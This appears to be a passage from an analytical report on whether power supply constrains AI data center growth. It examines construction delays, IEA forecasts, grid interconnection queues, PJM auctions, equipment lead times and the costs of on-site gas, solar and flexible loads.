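All five sites were late. Three passed the mark two to four months after the forecast date, and two had not passed it by the end of November. The result for Prometheus is partly due to a revised estimate, because Epoch AI removed six buildings in April 2026 after learning that they weren't used for the AI cluster. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that power problems would add months to construction times, and the forecast errors are about that size, though each could have had another cause.

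The first buildings at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene took 8 to 16 months, which fits Epoch AI's description of the largest data centers as going from empty land to operation in under two years. Reaching a full gigawatt took more than two years at New Carlisle (about 25 months) and Abilene (about 29). Colossus 2 took about 16 months, but it had the advantage of an existing building.

In August 2024, Epoch AI judged that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. Three campuses reached 1 GW four years early, but none is close to 5 GW. Fairwater in Wisconsin would need about 2.7 GW of facility power at its planned size. That plan is smaller and later than it was a year earlier, when Epoch AI expected the site to need 3.3 GW and be finished by September 2027.

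### Finished buildings without power

In 2025, news reports described completed data centers in Santa Clara, California, that stood empty because they had no electricity. The reports are strong evidence that one local utility was late in delivering power, but a few empty buildings would make little difference to national capacity.

The market for leased data centers offers only indirect evidence of how common such buildings are. The property firm CBRE counted 10.9 GW of capacity in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, of which 1.4%, or about 150 MW, was vacant (Vincent, 2026). Few finished data centers were waiting for a tenant, but a building that a tenant has leased and can't yet power may not count as vacant.

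### What the delay studies counted

The most quoted study of delays comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects. The firm tracked 777 data centers larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW of this capacity for 2026, across about 140 projects worldwide. About 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW or so had not progressed beyond the announcement, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline Climate concluded that 30–50% of the capacity scheduled for 2026 was unlikely to be ready on time.

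That forecast is more optimistic than the construction data behind it. Even if half the capacity were late, 8 GW would still have to open in 2026, but only 5 GW was under construction. The firm either expected some developers to build unusually fast or knew that its count of construction sites was incomplete.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the year's projects could face delays. By April, several news outlets were saying that half of American data centers had been delayed or canceled. But Sightline Climate had found only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026).

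Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis objected to counting announced projects, because many never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. They also said that two of the largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. One company advertised a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site. SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 very little over the previous six months. It sells that forecast, so it had a reason to defend it, but its objection is a good one.

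| Source | What it counted | Result | Causes given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Capacity due in 2025 | 26% delayed | Not divided by cause |
| Sightline Climate | Capacity due in 2026, worldwide | 30–50% expected to be late | Power, equipment and local opposition, without shares |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Change in forecast capacity for the end of 2026, North America | About 1% for cloud companies' own sites, under 5% for leased ones | Unrealistic announcements, construction problems, permits and opposition, without shares |
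| TechRadar | Value of projects delayed or canceled in early 2026 | $130 billion | Local opposition |

The last row comes from TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. These figures are not enough to calculate how much of the delay came from a lack of power. Dividing the delays by cause would also be difficult, because a single project can be delayed for several reasons. The New Mexico campus, for example, could count as a power delay, a permit delay or a case of local opposition.

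At other sites that SemiAnalysis examined, the delays had more ordinary causes. The neocloud Nebius promised 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW in mid-December, after suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took longer to install than the building took to construct. Core Scientific missed a target of 250 MW for its customer CoreWeave after permit problems, a redesign for Nvidia's new servers, and bad weather. Olivia Wang of Sightline told Latitude Media that smaller and newer developers had the worst delays. If so, inexperience explains some of the delays that people attribute to the grid.

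Cancellations rose later in 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. The estimate of lost capacity depends on whether that sum includes chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt with chips, the loss would be about 2 GW. At Cleanview's figure of $9–11 billion per gigawatt for an empty building with power, it would be 6 to 7 GW. Many of these projects might never have opened anyway.

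On-site power is less common than the best-known sites suggest. More than half of the data centers planned for 2026 were due to use the grid, and only 3% were due to rely entirely on their own plants, according to Latitude Media. Developers hadn't disclosed a power source for another quarter. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expected that by 2028 more than half of the new data centers each year would use on-site power.

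### The 20 GW expected for 2026

In March 2026, Dylan Patel, the chief executive of SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that America would add roughly 20 GW of capacity that year. Dylan Patel didn't say whether he meant IT power or facility power, or whether he included data centers that don't run AI.

North American customers absorbed a record 25 GW of data center capacity in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported in ServerNews' *ЦОД в Северной Америке освоили рекордные 25 ГВт* (2026). This measures demand, and customers can commit to a building long before it has electricity. CBRE, by contrast, counted only about 2.5 GW of net absorption in the main markets during all of 2025. Where's Your Ed At's *Where are all the data centers* fairly criticizes such reports for not showing how much capacity is coming online.

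Between the end of 2025 and the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 added about 1,010 MW of IT power, Abilene 620 MW and New Carlisle 410 MW. Together they added about 2 GW of IT power, or 2.4 to 2.9 GW of facility power, which is 12–14% of the expected 20 GW. Dozens of other sites also grew, so these figures are a minimum for total growth.

A rough estimate for the world comes out below the forecast. Epoch AI's 99 sites have 20.4 GW of facility power, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing:

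20.4 GW ÷ 0.46 ≈ 44 GW

Its earlier estimate for the end of 2025 was about 30 GW, which implies worldwide growth of 14 GW in 11 months. But the 90% range for coverage is 30% to 79%, so the total could be from 26 to 68 GW. Sites outside the database may also have older chips that need more power for the same computing. The estimate is a reason to doubt that the United States added 20 GW for AI alone, but it is too uncertain to prove the forecast wrong.

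A consistent count of all American data centers would be a better test. S&P Global put the data centers' total capacity at 62.2 GW in March 2026 and projected 151.7 GW by 2030, which would require growth of about 19 to 24 GW a year. If capacity grew steadily by 20 GW over 2026, the same count should show about 77 GW at the end of December.

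## What grid statistics and power-equipment markets show

Unlike capacity figures, electricity statistics show how much power data centers actually used. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization, estimated that the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that was 17% more than in 2024, and use by data centers built mainly for AI rose by 50%.

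American data centers used more than 200 TWh in 2025, or about 4.8% of the country's electricity. *AI for AI* puts their use in 2018 at 76 TWh, or 1.9%, so their consumption grew by an average of about 15% a year.

These figures are approximate because the IEA relies partly on estimates, and it wants technology companies to disclose their consumption more systematically. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (June 2026) put growth in 2025 at almost 20%, not 17%. Still, if power had capped AI that year, electricity use at AI sites would have risen by far less than 50%. Use might have grown even faster with more power, but consumption statistics can't settle this because they leave out the electricity that customers wanted and couldn't get.

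The IEA uses satellite images to track "AI factories", its name for the newest data centers designed for AI. In April 2026 it reported that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. By November their capacity had grown tenfold in two years, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). The first figure implies a doubling about every 11 months and the second about every seven, though the agency may have added sites to its list between the two reports.

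### The International Energy Agency's forecasts

The table shows how the IEA's forecasts of data center electricity use have changed.

| Published | Target year | Forecast for the world |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2026 | 620–1,050 TWh, with a central case just over 800 TWh |
| April 2025 | 2030 | About 945 TWh |
| April 2026 | 2030 | 950 TWh |
| November 2026 | 2030 | About 1,000 TWh |

The January 2024 forecast is the first whose target year has arrived, and its central case looks too high. If data centers' electricity use grows by another 17% in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh. The forecast also counted cryptocurrency mining, which used about 110 TWh in 2022. Adding the same amount for 2026 gives about 680 TWh, which is within the forecast's range but about 15% below its central case. The top of the range, over 1,000 TWh, received much of the attention at the time. The IEA now expects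 data centers to reach that level in 2030.

The agency's forecast was more accurate over a shorter period. It reported that growth in 2025 was in line with its projections, although it was comparing a one-year forecast with its own estimate of that year's growth.

The forecast for data centres' electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed. *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030* (James, 2026) still used the 945 TWh figure in July 2026. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) gives the November figure, which comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA* that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but not every government pledge.

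The IEA's forecast rose from 945 to 1,000 TWh, a small change compared with the increase in spending. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to grow by another 75% in 2026. The agency said bottlenecks had made faster growth before 2030 less likely despite this investment. Those bottlenecks included chips and memory, so the small change in the forecast can't be attributed to power constraints alone.

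The IEA expects growth to slow mostly in AI. Total data center use needs to grow by about 16% a year to reach 1,000 TWh in 2030, close to the 2025 rate. But in April 2026 the agency expected use by AI data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. Gülen (2025), in *IEA*, reported in November 2025 that the agency expected AI data centers to use five times as much electricity by 2030. If that forecast started from 2024, it is nearly the same as the later one, because growth of 50% in 2025 would leave a factor of 3.3 for the next five years.

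The agency's forecast for the United States is lower than Berkeley Lab's. In November 2025 it expected the United States to account for half of the world's growth in data center electricity use, according to TechCrunch's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies*. If world use grows to 1,000 TWh in 2030, half of that growth would bring American use to about 460 TWh, compared with the laboratory's central projection of 649 TWh.

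The two organizations' numbers are also hard to reconcile on total demand. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total American electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year through 2030. From a base of about 4,200 TWh, that is an increase of roughly 430 TWh in five years. The laboratory's projection would add about 450 TWh for data centers alone. If the laboratory is right, either total use will grow faster than the IEA expects or use outside data centers will have to fall slightly.

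### How power plants and data centers join the grid

A developer that wants to connect a new American power plant sends a request to the grid operator, which adds it to the interconnection queue. Operators generally process requests in the order they arrive and charge very little for a place in the queue.

The operator first carries out a system impact study, in which it adds the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand, looks for lines and other equipment that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. The developer then decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. If the developer continues, the operator works out how to connect the plant physically and gives the developer another cost estimate. The utility begins the upgrades only after both sides sign an interconnection agreement.

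One withdrawal can delay many other projects. When grid operators study a project, they assume that earlier projects will pay for the upgrades assigned to them. If one of those earlier projects drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies of the projects behind it. In one extreme case, a new study raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Grid operators now study projects in groups to make each withdrawal less disruptive, but the backlog has continued to grow.

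The median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect to the grid in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months, so much of the delay came from paperwork and studies, before construction of the upgrades began. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000.

Data centers and other large users go through a separate but similar process. The operator or utility models the grid at peak hours with the new load and identifies the upgrades it would need, which the utility then builds. A data center can therefore be delayed by a local substation upgrade even if the region has plenty of power plants. It can also be delayed by the queue for new power plants, since a region short of generation may need more plants before it can safely accept more demand.

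The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in grid connection queues worldwide. That number includes wind farms, solar plants and batteries, which would add to the supply if connected, as well as large users, so it doesn't measure how much computing is waiting for power.

### Why requests overstate demand

Texas has the clearest example of inflated demand. In October 2025, requests to connect data centers to ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, totaled 143.5 GW, while ERCOT's record for total demand was 85.9 GW. The requests also exceeded the 120 GW of new data center capacity that the IEA expects worldwide by the end of the decade, as reported in *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026).

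Some developers ask for a grid connection before they have a customer, and others submit the same project in several places. Both are sensible when a position in the queue costs little and the wait is long. But each extra request lengthens the wait, which gives other developers a reason to apply early too.

ERCOT doesn't expect most of these data centers to be built. Its 2025 forecast of 33 GW of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency data centers by 2031 is about 23% of the capacity in the queue. That is close to the 28% of power plant requests that developers have not withdrawn, though power plants may be a poor guide to data centers.

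Finished data centers also use less power than their developers requested. The IEA notes that operators add servers gradually, so it can take time for a site to need its full connection.

Inflated requests still cause delays, because a grid operator can't easily promise the same capacity to two customers, even if the first is using only part of it or may never build. Long waits are therefore good evidence that some developers can't connect when they want to, even though the size of the queue is a poor measure of how much power AI needs.

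The IEA's satellite data give a more realistic idea of what is coming. The agency tracks 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). That is about Britain's peak demand, but only about a third of what developers had requested in Texas.

### Capacity auctions in PJM

PJM operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., an area that includes Northern Virginia. It holds auctions to make sure there will be enough power in a future year. In these auctions, power plants promise to be available when demand is high, and they receive payments for this promise on top of what they earn by selling electricity. Electricity suppliers fund these payments and pass the cost on to homes and businesses.

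The total rose from $2.2 billion for the 2024/25 delivery year to $14.7 billion for 2025/26. The price can rise this sharply because every winning plant receives the same price, which depends on the most expensive plant needed. Suppose plants offer 100 GW for $50 per kilowatt and another 5 GW for $300. If the region needs 99 GW, every winning plant receives $50 per kilowatt and the total is about $5 billion. If it needs 2% more, or 101 GW, the price is six times as high, at $300, and the total is about $30 billion.

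This also means several causes can each explain most of a jump. Works in Progress reports that connecting 30% of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue would have cut the auction's cost by 63%, to about $5.4 billion. Lower data center demand would also have reduced the cost.

*AI for AI* reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers that PJM expected to open in 2027 and 2028. The 40% is a share of that auction's total cost, not of the earlier jump from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, and it depends on PJM's forecast. If developers don't build some of those data centers, customers will have paid to reserve power for them anyway, and the auction price will have exaggerated the shortage.

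High prices have not brought in much new supply. PJM's demand forecast for 2028/29 rose by about 2 GW, largely because of data centers, but the July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about 525 MW of new resources. Plants take years to build, and some developers who want to sell into the auction are still in the queue to connect to the grid. *AI for AI* adds that a new plant lowers the price its owner receives for electricity from all its other plants, so an owner with a large fleet may earn more by building slowly, even as demand grows.

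Calvin Butler, chief executive of the utility Exelon, warned that areas short of capacity could face rolling blackouts as soon as 2027. Utilities have an interest in such warnings, and Butler also argued that customers would have to pay more to fund new infrastructure. But the concern has some basis, because PJM failed to buy all the capacity it needed for projected demand in 2025.

The auctions show that reliable power in the region became scarce, but their cost is unlikely to have slowed AI much by itself. The total for all customers in the region, $14.7 billion, was less than 4% of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025. Households are much less able to absorb the increase. Residential bills, of which auction costs are only one part, rose by 20% in parts of New Jersey, and electricity costs became a central issue in the state's 2025 election for governor.

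*AI for AI* models what could happen if this continued in Texas. In this scenario, data centers add 6 GW of demand a year, other demand grows by 3% a year, and nobody builds new supply. The average wholesale price rises from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour in ten years. At $60, data centers use 56% of the electricity they would have used at $30, and other customers use only 25% of what they would have, so data centers get a growing share of a fixed supply.

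Both numbers are assumptions in the model, and the one for data centers looks too low. In Epoch AI's cost breakdown, doubling the price of electricity would raise the annual cost of an AI data center by only about 7%, which gives operators little reason to switch off half their chips. If data centers are less sensitive to price than the model assumes, a general shortage of electricity would fall even more heavily on homes and factories. It could raise bills across a region for years before it had much effect on AI.

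A company usually can't pay to move ahead in the interconnection queue. Even a data center willing to pay three times the normal price for electricity has to wait for the utility to study its connection and build the upgrades. Long waits are therefore a more serious sign of a limit than high prices are, because AI companies can pay more for power more easily than they can wait for it.

Electricity prices may not rise when data centers connect. The IEA points out that in places with spare supply, a large and steady customer can lower prices by spreading the cost of existing plants and lines over more electricity. Flat prices in a region are evidence that it has spare power, but data centers may still have trouble connecting there.

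### Transformers and gas turbines

Power equipment also has long lead times. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about the agency's work, gives two to three years for transformers and about five years for gas turbines. *AI for AI* gives five to seven years for new turbines. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that transformers could take two years to arrive, so the shortage had not eased two years later.

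Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% worldwide in 2025. This is strong evidence that buyers wanted more turbines than factories could quickly make, and it fits Musk's statement in February 2026 that manufacturers had sold out through 2030. It doesn't show how many turbines were for AI, because utilities also order them to replace old plants and meet other growth in demand.

Manufacturers have been cautious about expanding. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, they are likely to increase production modestly at existing factories and build few new ones. A new factory is profitable only if orders stay high for many years, and some of today's orders could be for data centers that developers later cancel.

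With a five-year wait, a developer that orders a large gas turbine at the end of 2026 will receive it around the end of 2031. New orders can therefore do little to increase the supply of power from large gas plants by 2030, the target year of many of the forecasts. The surge in orders in 2025 is a sign of current scarcity, but it should add power around 2030.

Stock prices suggest a constraint in the same part of the supply chain. The IEA compared the share prices of energy companies with those of AI companies since the release of ChatGPT. It found no general benefit to the energy sector, which is too large for AI to make much difference. But the shares of companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment had come to move more closely with those of AI companies. Investors apparently expected AI to increase sales of power equipment much more than sales of energy as a whole. That fits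 a shortage of ways to produce and deliver electricity quickly better than a shortage of fuel, but share prices reflect investors' hopes as well as what they know.

### Slow and fast places

Some of the longest waits are in places that already have many data centers. In November 2025, data centers in parts of Northern Virginia could wait up to ten years for a grid connection, and Dublin had paused new requests until 2028, according to TechCrunch. Existing data centers had used up much of the spare capacity of local lines and substations, so connecting each new one was more likely to require upgrading them.

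ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, connects power plants faster than any other American operator. Most operators prefer to finish the necessary upgrades before a plant starts running at full output. ERCOT lets a plant connect first and orders it to produce less when the lines are full. Plants elsewhere can request a similar arrangement, but 87% of requested capacity is for the slower kind of connection, because only plants with guaranteed access to the grid can receive capacity payments. ERCOT makes no such payments, so its plants don't have that reason to wait.

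A fast queue for power plants doesn't guarantee a fast connection for data centers. Even in Texas, a shortage of transmission lines reportedly limited the size of the Stargate campus in Abilene. ERCOT also forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028. Like other forecasts based on connection requests, this one could be wrong if it assumes too many new data centers.

The ten-year wait for grid power in Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub, didn't apply to the whole country and didn't stop the largest sites from growing elsewhere. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana passed 1 GW on grid power about two years after land clearing began. None of the sites that held the record for computing capacity between August 2024 and November 2026 was in Virginia, though developers may have chosen other states for cheaper land or lower taxes as well as power.

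Moving elsewhere may not suit a company that needs its data centers near customers or its existing sites, though closeness matters less for training than for some other kinds of computing. As developers fill the available capacity in one state after another, places with short waits also become harder to find, and delays like Northern Virginia's could become typical.

### China's power supply

The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* forecasts that electricity demand will grow by 5.5% in China in 2026 and by close to 2% in the United States. If China uses twice as much electricity as the United States, as Huang said of energy in general, its demand will grow by about 460 TWh in 2026, more than twice what all American data centers used in 2025.

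The International Energy Agency expects China to account for almost half of the growth in world electricity demand through 2030, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*. China's increase would be as large as the European Union's total consumption today. Most new demand in developing countries comes from industry, buildings and transport, so China is expanding its grid for many reasons besides AI.

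U.S. electricity use has also grown this quickly in the past. It rose by 5% a year or more at times between the 1950s and 1970s, as people bought air conditioners, refrigerators and washing machines, but was almost flat from 2005 to 2023. The country is therefore physically able to build faster than it has in recent years, although utilities, factories and regulators could take years to return to the earlier pace.

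China's plentiful power has not made up for its shortage of advanced chips, which is another reason to doubt that electricity alone determines how much AI a country can run.

### Several shortages at once

In April 2026, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* described tighter supplies of gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and other computer parts, as well as delays in grid connections and permits. It treats all of these as limits on how fast data centers can expand in the near term.

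The agency reached a similar conclusion in its *World Energy Outlook 2026* in November. Asianet Newsable (November 2026), in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, reported that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were all limiting growth. Some coverage simplified this, including the summary of Morales' article, "The real bottleneck isn't AI chips, but power grids". Two of the shortages the IEA listed, chip packaging and memory, are in the production of AI chips.

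O'Sullivan, describing the same report, also emphasizes the grid and says the difficulty lies more in delivering electricity than in generating it. A data center takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or a new substation takes about twice as long. That gap is smaller than the one Song and colleagues reported.

That gap is strong evidence that power delays individual projects, but it doesn't show that the world would have had more AI computing without those delays. If grid operators had connected every finished data center at once in 2026, the new sites would still have needed chips, and chipmakers were already short of memory. Companies might then have moved processors between sites without increasing the total. Faster connections would have added computing only where companies had spare chips or could have bought more.

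Conversely, the power shortage could have reduced chip production years earlier, if companies that expected to wait for power ordered fewer chips and so gave chipmakers less reason to expand. Queues, auction prices and lead times don't show which happened, because they measure only constraints on power, not on chips.

The length of a wait can also mislead, because the limit in any year depends on how much of each input arrives, not on how long ago the buyer had to order it. The wait for a turbine is five years, and *The IEA Weighs in* gives one to two years for high-end memory, but memory can still be the tighter limit. A company that ordered a turbine five years ago receives it today, while a buyer with no memory can't finish a single AI chip.

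Lead times are a better guide to what could happen next. If memory makers can expand within two years and grid operators need four to six years to build new lines, a chip shortage in 2026 could give way to a power shortage later in the decade. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Companies that secure grid connections and power equipment before then would be better placed than those that wait until chips are plentiful.

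## What cost and engineering studies say about getting power faster

A developer facing a long wait for the grid can build its own power plant, agree to use less electricity when the grid is strained, or split its computing among places with spare capacity. On 17 December 2025, Epoch AI argued that these options made the American power shortage much less serious than most people in the industry believed.

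### Epoch AI's argument

Epoch AI argued that American electricity supply had stayed flat because demand had, not because the country could no longer build. It expected American AI data centers to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, and used 100 GW, about 10% of the country's peak capacity, as an aggressive case. Adding 100 GW in four to five years would require growth of 2–3% a year, which the United States last saw in roughly the 1980s.

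Flat demand explains flat supply well, but it doesn't show how fast the country can build now. In PJM, about 24 GW of projects with signed interconnection agreements have ended since 2020 without operating, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The main reasons were refused permits, late equipment and failed financing, not a lack of demand.

Epoch AI's next premise was that chips cost about ten times as much as power, so a company willing to buy the chips will also pay extra for electricity. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made the same point in March 2026, in the interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He said an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and that doubling the price of electricity would raise this to $1.50. Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, average use and electricity price give the same increase:

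1.7 kW × 0.71 × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $0.10 an hour

This is the best-supported part of the argument, but it shows only that companies can afford the power. They also need a supplier who can deliver it in time.

Epoch AI expected gas, solar power with batteries, and load flexibility to cover about 100 GW by 2030. It concluded that power problems would add months, not years, to construction times. It thought companies complained about power partly because they faced real difficulties and partly because they wanted to pay less for it.

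### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas plant beside a data center can power it before a grid connection is ready. The most efficient kind, the combined-cycle plant, uses the turbine's exhaust heat to generate more electricity, but takes four to six years to plan and build in some regions. Developers who need power sooner choose smaller turbines, piston engines like those in trucks and ships, or fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Nebius uses ship engines at a New Jersey data center that serves Microsoft.

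The variety of gas-powered equipment is the main answer to Musk's warning that three companies cast all the blades for large turbines. Dylan Patel said SemiAnalysis was tracking 16 makers of such equipment, with data center orders totaling hundreds of gigawatts. He advised developers to accept inefficiency.

Epoch AI's own estimate relied on the large manufacturers. GE Vernova planned to build 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens planned 22 GW a year through 2027 and over 30 GW by 2028. Together they would make more than 200 GW by 2030. Epoch AI acknowledged that much of this would go to other buyers. American customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's, and grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand. With 30% as a rough American share:

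200 GW × 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 48 GW

AI would get only part of that turbine supply. GE Vernova said data centers and AI accounted for "only a small portion" of its backlog, although their share of recent orders at Siemens was 65%. Epoch AI argued that AI companies could outbid other customers for turbines. They probably could, but utilities elsewhere would then wait longer.

On-site power used to be very expensive because an off-grid site needs spare generators, but some AI companies now accept more downtime. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta aims for 99% availability at many of its AI data centers, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, and these centers have no backup generators. That saves about $1 million per megawatt.

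Large sites need a large gas pipeline too. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reported no known plans for an AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. By May 2026, xAI had turbines with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW in Southaven, so at least one company overcame that obstacle quickly.

Labor could be harder to expand. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW campus in Abilene. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take about 400,000 workers. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel called labor a "humongous constraint", but expected factories to assemble more of each data center in advance.

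### What a month of delay costs

In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel said 1 GW of computing rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Dylan Patel used a figure of about $10 billion.

$10–13 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $0.8–1.1 billion a month

They put the price of on-site gas generation at $1,500 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants and up to $3,500 for more expensive equipment. These are spoken estimates and not the result of a cost study, but they are well above the $900 that Epoch AI used for a gas plant in 2024. One gigawatt of generators would therefore cost $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. With Musk's ratio of about 1.7 for cooling and spare generators, a gigawatt of computing equipment needs:

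1.7 GW × $1,500–3,500 per kW ≈ $2.6–6.0 billion

The whole on-site plant costs about as much as two and a half to seven months of rent. A developer that got power a year sooner could scrap the plant when the grid connection arrived and still be better off. Fuel and maintenance barely change this result. If on-site electricity cost twice as much as grid power, the extra cost of roughly $590 million a year would equal two to three weeks of rent.

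But lost rent overstates the loss for a developer that hasn't bought its chips yet, because it can delay that expense along with the opening. If a chip costs $1.40 an hour and rents for $2, the margin is 30%, and a month's delay costs about $0.25–0.33 billion. At that rate, the plant has to bring the opening forward by 8 to 24 months to pay for itself. It is still worth building if the alternative is a wait of three years or more, but often not if the wait is one year. If the chips have already arrived, most of their cost continues while they sit idle, and the loss is close to the full rent.

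### Solar power and the November 2026 study

An off-grid solar site runs on its panels during the day, charges batteries with the surplus, and uses the batteries or a gas generator at night. Epoch AI calculated that if the United States kept installing 40 GW of panels a year, the 200 GW added in five years would produce 40 GW on average, a fifth of their rated power. By the same ratio, a 1 GW data center needs about 5 GW of panels, which cover 150 square kilometers, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan.

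Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compared three ways to power an AI training site at 4,317 locations across the continental United States: a grid connection, a gas plant with diesel backup, and solar panels with batteries. The modeled site had 100,000 H100s and a maximum load of about 131 MW. One solar design distributed alternating current (AC), as the grid does, and the other used direct current (DC) throughout. Panels, batteries and chips all work on DC, so the second design avoids some equipment and losses.

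The study simulated each site's hourly demand, including cooling, and looked for the cheapest version of each off-grid system that could meet the full load in 99% of hours. DC solar was 18% cheaper than AC solar on average. In West Texas, it cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 33 cents for AC. The worst run of cloudy days affected cost more than total sunshine did. A site in Colorado and one in northern California got about the same sunlight over a year, but power cost 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

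On these costs alone, the grid usually won. Newkirk and colleagues then added the value of the computing lost while each system was under construction, at the H100 rental price of $2.40 an hour:

speed-adjusted cost = (building costs + running costs + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

They discounted future costs and electricity at 7% a year. They assumed solar would take two years, gas about four, and the grid two and a half to five, depending on the region. DC solar was now cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in 15%. When they cut the time for gas to three years, DC solar was cheapest in 56% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

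The value they put on time is slightly higher than in the example above. A month has about 730 hours, so the loss on 100,000 chips would be $175 million a month, or about $1.3 billion per gigawatt of maximum load.

The result depends heavily on the assumed construction times. The two-year figure for solar, which the researchers say industry experts supported, is at the fast end of the range in a late-2024 report. As Epoch AI quotes it, that report allowed one to two years for land and permits plus one to two years for construction. In December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt-scale data center planned to run mainly on solar power. The four-year figure for gas is longer than xAI took with mobile turbines, and the researchers left piston engines and fuel cells for later research. For the grid, they used waiting times for power plants, which may differ from those for data centers.

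The study also counted lost rent rather than lost profit. At the median location, solar is cheaper than waiting for the grid only if an hour of a chip's time is worth more than $1.61. A developer that hasn't bought its chips yet could subtract their cost, $1.40 an hour, from the $2.40 rent. An hour would then be worth $1.00, and waiting for the grid would be cheaper in most places. The study is good evidence that years of waiting can cost more than expensive electricity, but weaker evidence that solar is the best way to avoid the wait.

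### Load flexibility

The Duke University report *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much new demand the existing grid could serve if large new users switched off or ran on their own power in the busiest hours.

The study used nine years of hourly demand data from 22 grid areas that cover 95% of the country's peak load. It treated each area's highest summer and winter demand as the most the area could serve in that season, then added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would exceed that limit. For example, suppose an area has a summer record of 100 GW and adds 10 GW of data centers. The data centers can run at full power when other customers use 85 GW, but if the others use 94 GW, the total would reach 104 GW, so the data centers have to cut 4 GW, or 40% of their use.

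The researchers increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it could use in a year:

| Share of energy cut | New load, US | Hours with some cut per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

In 88% of the hours when its power was reduced, the new load still received at least half. At the 0.25% level, the average reduction lasted 1.7 hours.

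The researchers warned that this was not an accurate estimate of how much load the grid could add, because they left out transmission lines and the time plants need to start or change output. But they also left out the reserves that utilities keep above past record demand, an omission that would make the estimate too low.

In November 2026, Johnson, Blanford and Bistline tested the idea in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, using a model that chooses which plants run each hour in 16 regions. The annual totals were similar to Duke's. The existing system could serve 50 GW of new load with cuts of less than 0.1% to that load's annual energy use. But in 14 of the 16 regions, the new load had to drop by more than 90% in at least one hour, while a trial at a working AI data center had cut power use by 25% for three hours.

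The Duke method also leads to such deep cuts. In the hour when other customers' demand sets the record, it leaves no room under the limit, so the new data centers have to give up all their grid power. In the 50 GW case, no region needed cuts in more than 20 hours a year. Shutting down 1 GW of computing completely for 20 hours would lose $23–30 million in rent, far less than a month's delay would. It would also fit within the downtime that Meta already accepts. However, the data center operator would have to save and restart its training runs, and the grid operator would have to trust it to switch off.

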